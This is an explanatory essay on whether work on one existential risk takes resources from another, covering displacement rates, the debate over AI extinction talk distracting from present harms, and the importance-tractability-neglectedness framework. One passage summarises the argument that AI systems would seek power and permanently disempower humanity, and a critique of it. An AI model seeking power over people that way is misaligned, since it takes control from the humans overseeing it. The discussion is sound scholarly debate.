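# Does work on one existential risk come at the expense of another? Opportunity cost in setting priorities

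## What it means to say that one risk takes resources from another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most discussed examples are pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each is now a risk area, a field of work with its own researchers, charities, funders and officials, and these fields draw on overlapping supplies of money, expertise and public interest. People who work in one area therefore often hear that they are taking resources from a more important one.

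Suppose a foundation has $1 million left in this year's budget. It can spend the money either on a team that would detect new pathogens earlier or on AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. A biologist must also choose between two full-time jobs, one at a pathogen surveillance laboratory and one with a group that tests whether AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon. If both choose AI safety, pandemic prevention may lose $1 million and a biologist. But it would lose very little if another funder paid for the detection team and the laboratory hired its second choice, who was nearly as good.

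### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it falls outside this definition because humanity could eventually recover. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is premature extinction, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

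The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If the foundation's next best option was AI safety, the opportunity cost of the pathogen grant is the good that the AI safety grant would have done. The idea also appears in the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual that British civil servants must follow when they propose significant public spending, along with a warning about sunk costs. Money that a laboratory spent on its building last year is gone and should not affect what the laboratory does next. The building still has an opportunity cost, because the laboratory could sell it or use it for something else.

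Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of a resource, given what people already spend. It can differ greatly from average value. *Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory page from the effective altruism movement, uses the standard example of water and diamonds. Water keeps everyone alive, yet one more gallon is worth almost nothing to someone with a working tap, while one more diamond is worth a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people work on pandemics and each does 10 units of good on average, but the next recruit would add only 2. A hundred people work on AI safety and each does 5 units on average, and the next recruit would add 4. The biologist would then do more good in AI safety, even though pandemic prevention has the higher average. The drop from 10 to 2 is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit spent on a problem does less good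 than the one before. This is also why people treat neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, as a sign that further resources would do much good.

Fungibility is how easily someone can move a resource from one use to another. Earmarking money for one use hides its fungibility. Sanjay Joshi, writing about a charity that treats parasitic worms, describes the standard worry that a donation for deworming frees up the charity's own funds, which it then spends on more sanitation work. A charity with only one programme cannot shift money this way. The same thing happens between funders. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Revisiting leverage* (2018), uses "funging" for spending that crowds out money other funders would have given, and "leverage" for influence on how others spend.

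The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. *Additionality Guide* (Dancer, 2014), a British government handbook for judging local development schemes, gives an example. Employment in a district rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 over ten years, but it would have reached 15,000 without the scheme, so the scheme added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000, the same scheme with the same final figure would have added 15,000. Similarly, the biologist's effect on pandemic prevention is the difference between her work there and the work of whoever would otherwise have taken the post.

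### Three claims inside the phrase "zero-sum"

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain exactly equals another's loss. *The Altruism Budget* (Gee and Meer 2019) applies the term to charity in this strict sense: fundraising is zero-sum if a donation to one cause reduces donations to another by the same amount. In arguments about existential risk, people use the term more loosely and tend to conflate three claims that need separate support.

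- The accounting claim: a resource can be used only once. An hour spent on AI safety is not an hour spent on pandemics.
- The causal claim: more for one risk leads to less for another.
- The normative claim: one of the two risks should therefore be set aside.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make all three claims within a few paragraphs of their essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They defend what is now called the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about AI's present harms or action on them. They argue that institutions have finite resources, so making extinction from AI a global priority would divert resources from those harms. They conclude that it should not be a global priority, given how unlikely they think it is, but they do not want research on it to stop.

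The accounting claim is true but close to trivial, and it does not establish the causal claim. In the early 2000s, for example, many economists opposed paying for HIV treatment in poor countries, arguing that $300 for a course of drugs meant fewer bed nets against malaria. This was true of any particular $300. But the economist Justin Sandefur argues in *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, published in the magazine Asterisk, that the trade-off rarely appeared in practice. PEPFAR, the American programme that paid for the drugs, raised new money. The Bush White House could win a very large increase in foreign aid by promising to halt an epidemic, and it probably could not have moved the same money to bed nets.

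The economists' argument lacked a premise about the total. If a budget is fixed and fully used, and only two risks draw on it, then a dollar more for one means a dollar less for the other. British ministries, for example, mostly fund proposals from departmental budgets that the government has set in advance, and the *Green Book* tells officials to treat the overall level of spending as already decided. A new programme in a ministry with no spare money has to displace other spending, but that spending could be on road signs rather than on another existential risk.

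Sandefur's point does not eliminate opportunity cost, however, because new money also has alternative uses. His colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, replied that officials should still have compared a range of options by cost-effectiveness before choosing one. If the White House could have raised several billion dollars for a better programme, the loss of that programme was an opportunity cost of PEPFAR, even though no malaria budget shrank. The size of that cost depends on whether the better programme was ever politically possible.

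The causal claim that funding one risk reduces funding for another also does not establish the normative claim that the trade is a bad one. That depends on how much good the money does in each field. Suppose that each additional $1 million for AI safety reduces funding for pandemic prevention by $400,000. If a marginal dollar does equal good in both fields, the result is a net gain equivalent to $600,000. If a marginal dollar does three times as much good in pandemic prevention, the $400,000 would have done more good there than the $1 million does in AI safety, so the result is a net loss.

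Even if the last million dollars spent on AI safety would have done more good in pandemic prevention, it does not follow that anyone should stop funding AI safety. With diminishing returns, each dollar moved from AI safety to pandemic prevention makes the next dollar more valuable in AI safety and less valuable in pandemic prevention. The case for moving money therefore weakens as the money moves, and it may well disappear long before AI safety has lost all its funding. Someone who wants to close a whole field needs a further argument, for instance that its work does no good at any scale. That argument does not depend on whether the field takes resources from others.

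### The displacement rate

The causal claim comes in degrees, and it helps to have a number for it. The displacement rate is how much one area loses for each unit another gains. If area A gains an amount ΔA, and area B changes by ΔB as a result, the rate is

d = −ΔB / ΔA

with both changes counted against what would have happened otherwise. The two areas together then gain ΔA × (1 − d). For a gain of $1 million to AI safety the cases look like this:

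| Displacement rate | Effect on pandemic prevention | The two areas together | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses $1 million | no change | a funder splits a fixed budget between these two risks only |
| between 0 and 1, say 0.4 | loses $400,000 | gain $600,000 | a donor cuts several other gifts, one of them to pandemic prevention |
| 0 | no change | gain $1 million | a donor would otherwise have bought a house |
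| below 0, say −0.2 | gains $200,000 | gain $1.2 million | a donor who came for AI safety learns about pandemics and gives to both |

Two areas are fully zero-sum only at a rate of 1, when one loses as much as the other gains. A negative rate, known as crowding in, means that support for one area raises support for the other. The rate can also exceed 1, at least over short periods. If an AI safety group hires the director of a small surveillance laboratory and the laboratory then closes, AI safety gains one person while the laboratory's field loses a dozen.

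The rate at which work on one risk takes resources from work on another may differ by direction. AI safety groups hire biologists, but a pathogen laboratory has little use for most AI researchers. The rate may also change as a field grows. A laboratory with forty good applicants for every post can easily replace the first biologist who leaves for AI safety, but may struggle to replace the fiftieth.

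The rate also depends on where one draws the boundary. British evaluators have used such rates for years, usually as percentages, and Dancer's handbook offers a scale that runs from 0% (no one else affected) through 25, 50 and 75% to 100% (everything the project produces is matched by a loss elsewhere). Its figures for City Challenge, an urban regeneration programme in England, show how much the rate can vary. Losses elsewhere offset 10% of the programme's housing gains within the target neighbourhoods, 38% within the district, 84% within the county and 100% within the region. The programme mostly shifted housing from one place to another, which figures for the target neighbourhoods alone would not have shown. Anyone asking whether AI safety displaces pandemic prevention must also choose a boundary. The rate could be 1 within one foundation's grants but near 0 across philanthropy as a whole,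 because other funders fill the gap. The period covered matters too, since a gift this year can reduce next year's giving.

The rate measures dollars, hours or people, not the good they do, so a field can suffer a serious loss even at a low rate if the few people who leave are the ones it can least replace.

### Where the loss falls

Resources that go to one risk often come from somewhere other than work on another risk. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, notes that the money a fundraising campaign brings in might otherwise have gone to a different charity, or the donor might have saved it or spent it on personal consumption. Suppose three donors each give $1 million to pandemic prevention. The first takes it from a planned gift to AI safety, the second takes it from a planned gift to an opera house, and the third puts off buying a yacht. Pandemic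 prevention gains the same amount each time, but only the first gift comes at the expense of work on another existential risk. The opera house's loss is real, but it doesn't make humanity less safe.

Abraham Rowe (2025) illustrates this with a numerical example in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*. An adviser who persuades a careful donor to move $1 million from a project that yields 95 units of value per dollar to one that yields 105 creates 10 million units. An adviser who persuades an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from something useless to a project that yields 10 units per dollar creates the same amount. The two advisers do equal good because the careful donor's money would have produced 95 units per dollar anyway. Rowe grants that the argument weakens if causes differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude. In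 that case, moving money from one risk to another could do more good, or more harm, than redirecting money that would have been spent on yachts.

### Four resources that may behave differently

So far the examples have mostly been about money, which is the easiest case. Money can be divided and saved, and a dollar from an AI safety donor will pay a pandemic researcher's salary as well as any other dollar. This fungibility makes displacement easy when the total is fixed, but often it isn't. Gee and Meer use the term "altruism budget" for everything a person gives, including time and goods, and ask whether that budget is fixed or can expand. A donor who gives more to one risk must give less to something else if the budget is fixed, but may simply give more in total if it can expand.

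Skilled labour is less flexible than money, because a working hour can go to only one task and people cannot quickly retrain for another field. Two fields compete hard for staff when they need the same people, as both fields in the biologist's case do, and barely compete when they need different skills. Many fields need experienced managers and officials who know how to get a policy adopted, so they compete hard for them too. The supply of skilled people can grow, but training takes years. Competition for staff can also hurt a field whose own funding has not changed. A new grant to AI safety, for example, can pay for hiring people whom pandemic laboratories wanted, or raise the salaries those laboratories must pay. Rowe regards this as a strong objection to his own emphasis on money, since in a field short of talent, misplacing a person may be a greater loss than misplacing a grant.

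Public attention seems the clearest case of a fixed supply when it is measured in minutes, but the limit on minutes doesn't determine how concerned people are about each risk. A news bulletin has only so many minutes, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to, as Richards and colleagues note, so a whole society can settle on a few topics at once. A reader who spends ten minutes on an article about AI has ten fewer for an article about pandemics. That reader may still come away more worried about pandemics, having taken in the general idea that civilisation is fragile. The reader may also become less worried about pandemics if the new threat makes the old one look manageable.

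Political capacity is the ability of governments to act. It depends on legislative time, officials' working hours, and leaders' willingness to use their influence on a cause. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws a year, so a bill on AI may take the only opening in a session and keep a bill on laboratory safety from passing that year, or it may take an opening that nobody else wanted. Political capacity can also serve two purposes at once, which a dollar or an hour usually cannot. For example, a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders could guard against a dangerous pathogen whether a person designed it unaided or with the help of AI.

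## Arguments for and against treating priorities as either/or

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, who included leading AI researchers and technology executives, did not ask anyone to choose between the three risks. Critics replied that institutions would end up choosing anyway. Most of the debate since then has been over whether to prioritize preventing extinction from AI or addressing AI's present harms, such as biased software and mass surveillance. But the same reasoning applies to other existential risks, and some critics made that argument directly.

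### The finite-attention argument

Richards and colleagues make the most careful case for a trade-off. They argue that resources and attention are both finite and that people copy one another's focus, so regulators and researchers will work on some of AI's risks and neglect others. They expect climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to lose attention as well. They use the limits on attention to answer the objection that extinction and present harms could both be priorities, since people who want to prioritize extinction usually want action on present harms too.

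If officials and journalists pick up a narrow interest in rogue superintelligence (AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task), other topics will probably get less attention, but a broad interest in whether AI is dangerous may draw more attention to biased software. Richards and colleagues expect the narrow kind but don't say why.

Richards and colleagues also argue that rules written with superintelligence in mind may fit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. These aims would conflict even if regulators had unlimited time and money. Not every rule creates such a conflict, and Richards and colleagues accept that almost everyone can support keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

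Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as a precedent. An impact could end humanity, but because one is improbable, societies spend little on preventing it and have concentrated on problems such as the move to clean energy. This shows that people rank risks partly by probability, but not that money for deflecting asteroids would have come out of clean energy, and the paper cites no case in which it did.

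Part of their argument is true by definition. They take "global priority" to mean one of society's highest priorities, and only so many things can be among the highest, so if AI moves up the ranking, something else moves down. But something can move down the ranking and still receive more money. For example, a city that makes flood defence its first priority after a bad winter may also spend more on its second priority if it raises taxes.

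The essay's boldest claim is that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. Scarcity can't explain this asymmetry, because a minute that a regulator spends on biased hiring software is also a minute not spent on extinction risk. One could defend the claim by arguing that fixing present problems also makes extinction less likely, which Brauner and Chan accept in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* while taking extinction seriously. One could also argue that extinction from AI is so improbable that neglecting it does almost no harm, but that defence depends on how small the risk is, not on whether one priority displaces another.

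*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and questions whether extinction from AI was as pressing as other threats. When the essay appeared, a pandemic was still under way, Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. It argues that if the industry leaders who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to those leaders, but as a test of priorities it confuses when the harm would occur with when people must act to prevent it. If making a dangerous system safe takes fifteen years of research, and someone will build the system in ten, the research should have started five years ago.

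### Talk of extinction as a shield

Talk of one risk could also harm work on another without competing for scarce resources. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons to stop discussing extinction. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

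In a 2024 blog post, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that technology companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as safety-minded, which draws attention away from the harms they are causing now. He also argued that politicians use it to distract from their own failure to deal with those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument.

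Suppose reporters ask a company why its hiring software rejects women more often than men, and the company responds by announcing a research grant on superintelligence. If the reporters write about the grant instead, the company escapes pressure that might have made it fix the software. The people whom the software rejects could then be worse off, even if the grant is small and takes money from nobody (a displacement rate of zero for money).

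This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on an audience that is easily misled. Reporters could easily write about both the grant and the software. It would also be strange for a company to seek lighter regulation by telling legislators that its products might one day kill everyone.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is more moderate. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. Part of its objection is that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, receive outsized resources. That could be true even if neither movement had taken resources from anyone else.

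### The argument set out in premises

These criticisms mostly appeared in editorials, interviews and blog posts. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to turn them into an argument that someone could check step by step. They published the result in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, and they say that it is a plausible reconstruction which they do not attribute to any one critic. It runs as follows:

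1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives come to dominate debates on AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
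3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT both drew in investors and alarmed people. Extra investment might in any case pay for work on present harms. ChatGPT's release surely explains most of the increase, but that doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from people describing AI as powerful enough to end the world.

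They reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside executives, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they already have power and money. Their comparison with tobacco and energy companies is weaker than it looks, because those companies played down the dangers of their products. The precedent doesn't explain why an executive would instead sign a statement about extinction. A list of signatories also doesn't show whom ministers listen to.

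The evidence on how companies frame public discussion is thin. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from raising safety risks with regulators, which suggests the company was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. But Google was responding to a scandal it could hardly ignore, so its response is weak evidence of what companies discuss when they can choose the subject. A company could also restrict its staff while its executives gave speeches about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues concede that framing could cause some distraction if it dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

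For legislation, their main example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These cases show that politicians can act on present harms while others are talking about extinction, but not how much more the same politicians would have done otherwise. For example, a government might pass six laws on present AI harms one year and nine the next, when extinction fills the news. If it would have passed twelve without that news, the attention to extinction still prevented three laws.

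The same difficulty affects their reply to the second premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may increase attention to other risks, citing the blogger Erich Grunewald's data on search interest and funding for AI ethics. Even if both fields grew, one may have drawn attention away from the other, which might have grown faster alone.

They show that critics have not proved that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is a good reason not to assert it with confidence, but they sometimes claim more than this. A lack of evidence of harm would suggest that such talk is harmless only if someone had looked where the harm would show up, and checking a handful of bills and corporate statements is a limited search. They accept that there may be some distraction, even if it isn't significant, and that trade-offs between AI risks may exist.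 For example, someone worried about present harms might put money into removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might regard that work as ineffective.

The reconstruction also makes the critics' position easier to attack than necessary. The reconstructed argument requires all four effects, so refuting one defeats it, but a critic needs only one effect that distracts. The finite-attention argument isn't on the list. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the essay by Richards and his co-authors, but for its separate claim that humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI.

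Neither author's job makes an argument wrong, but two affiliations are reasons to look closely at the choice of examples. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk and published a well-known letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. If such campaigns do distract people, his employer bears some of the responsibility. On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the finite-attention essay, is a vice president at Google, and the essay argues against regulating AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons research.

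### Why not care about both?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made an elementary mistake about risk. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he uses that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that humanity should accept from a technology that could wipe it out. People who want to set the issue aside therefore carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to keep discussing it.

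Price questions why anyone should have to choose between addressing present and future harms. He argues that good regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions made now may constrain later ones. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this favours an integrated approach, since narrow specialists are likely to waste effort.

Price's principle is a sound rule for what to ignore, but it is much less useful for deciding what to fund. Many risks clear its low bar, including asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, so a minister with money for two programmes still has to choose. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 lives, and a 1-in-100 chance means 80 million. Both risks pass Price's test, although the second is 100,000 times larger.

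Price's argument about the burden of proof also leaves out one of two possible mistakes. He stresses the harm of wrongly dismissing a real risk, while Richards and colleagues worry about the harm of wrongly prioritising an unreal one. That second harm is large if the displacement rate is high and small if it is near zero. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs every earthly concern however unlikely it is. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, which answers the comparison only for someone who believes those probabilities.

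### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

People on both sides often describe the choice as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that each label covers a cluster of separate questions. (Carina Prunkl later co-wrote the reconstruction of the distraction argument, so the two papers are not fully independent.) They separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

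- capabilities: whether to study the AI systems that exist now or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
- certainty: whether to concentrate on well-understood problems or include speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to favour the very large ones.

Many problems don't fit the usual division between the present, immediate, certain and moderate and the advanced, distant, speculative and extreme. Swoboda and colleagues describe researchers who took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system already existed, and the possible harm was extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone give examples of ordinary current systems that might have very long-lasting effects. Injustices that algorithms perpetuate today might entrench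 inequality for generations, and data-hungry applications might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions because neither camp sees them as its own.

They also show how the labels lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping the word "long-term" because many estimates of when AI will rival humans had by then fallen from decades to less than ten years.

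If the categories overlap, some of the apparent competition comes only from how projects are classified. A project on AI and chemical weapons could count towards either field, and a funder who pays for it hasn't chosen between them. But a study of how to control a future superintelligence and a study of bias in today's credit scoring differ widely on all four dimensions, and a foundation that can afford only one of them still faces an opportunity cost.

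### Does everything distract from everything?

People who worry about extinction often reply that the distraction argument would apply to any cause. If attention is finite, then cancer research distracts from road safety, and road safety distracts from literacy. They say that since nobody complains about those cases, scarcity can't be the real objection to talking about extinction.

This refutes the idea that finite attention alone makes a topic harmful, but it leaves open whether two particular topics compete. Cancer and road safety mostly involve different specialists and ministries, whereas the same official may handle both extinction from AI and bias in AI. At a newspaper with two technology reporters, a long feature on superintelligence may well replace one on facial recognition.

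Closeness can also help, and Häggström describes both possibilities with a simple model. Let A be AI safety and B be AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation, and let C be the two together. If C has a fixed pool of attention, whatever A gains B loses. But interest in A may enlarge C. Since C is the sum of A and B, the displacement rate is

d = 1 − ΔC / ΔA

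so B gains only if the whole field grows by more than A does. Suppose a newspaper runs 30 stories a year on AI safety and 70 on AI ethics, and the first number rises to 50. If the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 50 stories and the rate is 1. If the total rises to 110, ethics falls to 60 and the rate is 0.5. If the total rises to 130, ethics gains 10 stories and the rate is −0.5. Häggström calls the direction an empirical question and thinks the early evidence points towards a gain for AI ethics, though not conclusively.

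Another weakness of the reply is that all causes do compete when someone is deciding where to give a fixed sum. That donor has to weigh cancer against literacy, unpleasant as the comparison is. This is a reason to compare the two causes, and it is a mistake to treat it as a reason to stop talking about one of them.

The word "distraction" also implies a judgement about whether the risk is real. Nobody calls a fire alarm a distraction from a lesson if the school is on fire. Critics who use the word usually think the risk isn't real, and examples about cancer and road safety don't address that belief, because everyone agrees that both of those problems are real.

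### Rivalry between groups

The complaint may be so common about AI because the two groups are competing for standing. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that the people who warned about it were right and the people who dismissed the warnings were wrong, which lends weight to everything else the first group says. Publicity for one problem tends to help another when the same campaigners care about both, but opposing groups may see each other's publicity as a loss even if no money moves.

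Some evidence supports this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, said the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Richards and colleagues noted that leaders in AI ethics were conspicuously missing from the signatories of the 2023 statement. Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He places himself mainly on the AI safety side, and his account of what his colleagues say in private is an impression, not a survey. Still, the pattern in published writing is easy to check and needs some explanation.

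Rivalry doesn't explain all the criticism of AI safety. Anyone who thinks a theory is baseless has a reason to say so when journalists keep bringing it up, whatever they feel about its supporters. They may also fear that joining in now will make their own cause look foolish later. Standing can also be a resource. If a minister appoints ten advisers on AI and eight of them work on extinction, specialists in discrimination have lost seats that they might have used to change policy. In that case, rivalry is one way displacement happens. Even if envy drove every critic of AI safety, they could still be right about where the attention went.

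### What the dispute turns on

Häggström thinks the central question is whether the existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom he quotes, calls it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if she is wrong, silencing the subject could be disastrous. He complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the arguments for the risk fail, and he looks to psychology for the reason.

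At least some critics do explain why they doubt that AI poses an existential risk. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would depend on humans for power, chips and maintenance, and that people would have many chances to intervene before it no longer needed them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He grants that power is useful, but writes that although money would help him with many of his own goals, he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI poses an existential risk, someone must show that AI systems would want power strongly enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

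Thorstad himself concludes that doubts about the likelihood of such threats may make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health and climate change. This argument doesn't depend on distraction, but it does depend on how much the doubts lower the estimated risk, since refuting an argument that a risk is high doesn't show that it is low.

Agreeing about displacement would therefore not settle the main disagreement. Suppose two officials are considering a project that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one per cent of its present size, and they agree that the same money would save 1,000 lives if spent on present harms. One official puts the risk at 1 in 10, so she expects the project to save 8 million lives and would approve it even if it displaced work on present harms one for one. The other puts the risk at 1 in a million, so he expects it to save 80 lives and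 would oppose it at any displacement rate above 0.08. Learning that the rate was exactly 0.3 would not change either official's mind.

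## How to value the next dollar or the next hour

The two officials already had a figure for what their project would achieve, but funders of work on existential risk rarely do. A health charity can estimate how many deaths its bed nets prevented last year, but nobody can count the extinctions a laboratory prevented. People who compare these risks therefore calculate the value of the next dollar from quantities that are easier to estimate, or at least to guess.

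### Three ratios

The most common way to do this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it exact definitions in late 2014. Each term is a ratio:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
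- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, because each appears in one numerator and one denominator. The product is the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of money. If the dollar is replaced with an hour or a worker, the product is the marginal value of labour.

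In a hypothetical example, solving all of problem A would do 1,000 units of good, and solving all of problem B would do 100. A 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of either problem. A already receives $200 million and B receives $10 million.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 10 | 1 |
| Percentage points solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Percentage increase in resources per extra $1 million | 0.5 | 10 |
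| Good done per extra $1 million | 0.5 | 1 |

The next million is better spent on B, even though A is ten times as large a problem and equally tractable. It would raise B's budget by 10% but A's by only 0.5%.

Real gaps in neglectedness can be much wider than this. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on fighting factory farming at under $100 million. The guide scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so readers can add scores instead of multiplying.

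The formula is true by definition. In the discussion of *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, one reader objected that the formula achieves nothing, because splitting a best guess into three factors and recombining them only returns the original guess. That is right if the three factors come from the same hunch. But a researcher can look up roughly what a field spends, and can discuss how bad a pandemic would be without knowing anything about laboratory budgets, though tractability remains mostly guesswork.

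### Logarithmic returns

The table covers only the next million. To know how long B stays ahead, a funder has to know how quickly returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, whether the doubling is from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. If x is spending in millions of dollars, the total value of work in an area is

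V = k × ln(x)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that combines importance with tractability. The marginal value is the slope of this curve, k/x, so it halves whenever spending doubles. In area A, 1% more resources does 1 unit of good (a tenth of a point, at 10 units a point), which makes k equal to 100. In area B, k is 10. Dividing by current spending gives 100/200 = 0.5 and 10/10 = 1, as in the table.

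Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, gives a reason to expect returns to follow this curve in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He starts with a single problem that is either solved completely or not at all, and supposes that nobody knows even roughly how hard it is. For example, suppose that finding a way to stop any airborne virus from spreading indoors might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, and that each doubling of spending within that range is equally likely to bring success. The range contains about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of success, but the first costs $1 million and the last about $500 million. Although success would come all at once, the chance of having solved the problem, as estimated at the start, rises logarithmically with total spending.

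Cotton-Barratt makes a companion argument about fields with many separate problems. If the difficulty of the problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are on average no more rewarding than easy ones, then researchers who take the easy ones first will find that each new batch takes several times as many resources as the last and is worth about the same. This pattern of logarithmic returns holds approximately even when researchers know little about which problems are easy. He simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers worked on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value would have halved when total spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but it fell only by a factor of about 1.4.

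The evidence comes mostly from science and industry. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources going into science grow exponentially. American approvals of new drugs show the same pattern. Both fit a logarithmic curve but could have other explanations. Cotton-Barratt says the drug figures may not be entirely due to researchers having used up the easy discoveries. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted leading contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where returns diminish more slowly.

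Most work on existential risk is recent, and none of these examples is about preventing a catastrophe. The curve is a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows little about a field. It can't hold indefinitely, because the probability of extinction can't fall below zero.

The choice of curve affects how much more money the better area should get, but not which area is better now, as long as the funder has the current marginal values right. With logarithmic returns, B's marginal value falls from 1 to A's 0.5 when its budget doubles to $20 million, so B should get the next $10 million. With square-root returns, it doesn't fall that far until the budget reaches $40 million, so B should get the next $30 million.

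### Dividing a budget

A budget is best divided when the last dollar does equal good in every area that gets money. If the last dollar did more good in area B than in area A, the funder could do more good by moving money from A to B until the difference disappeared. An area gets nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

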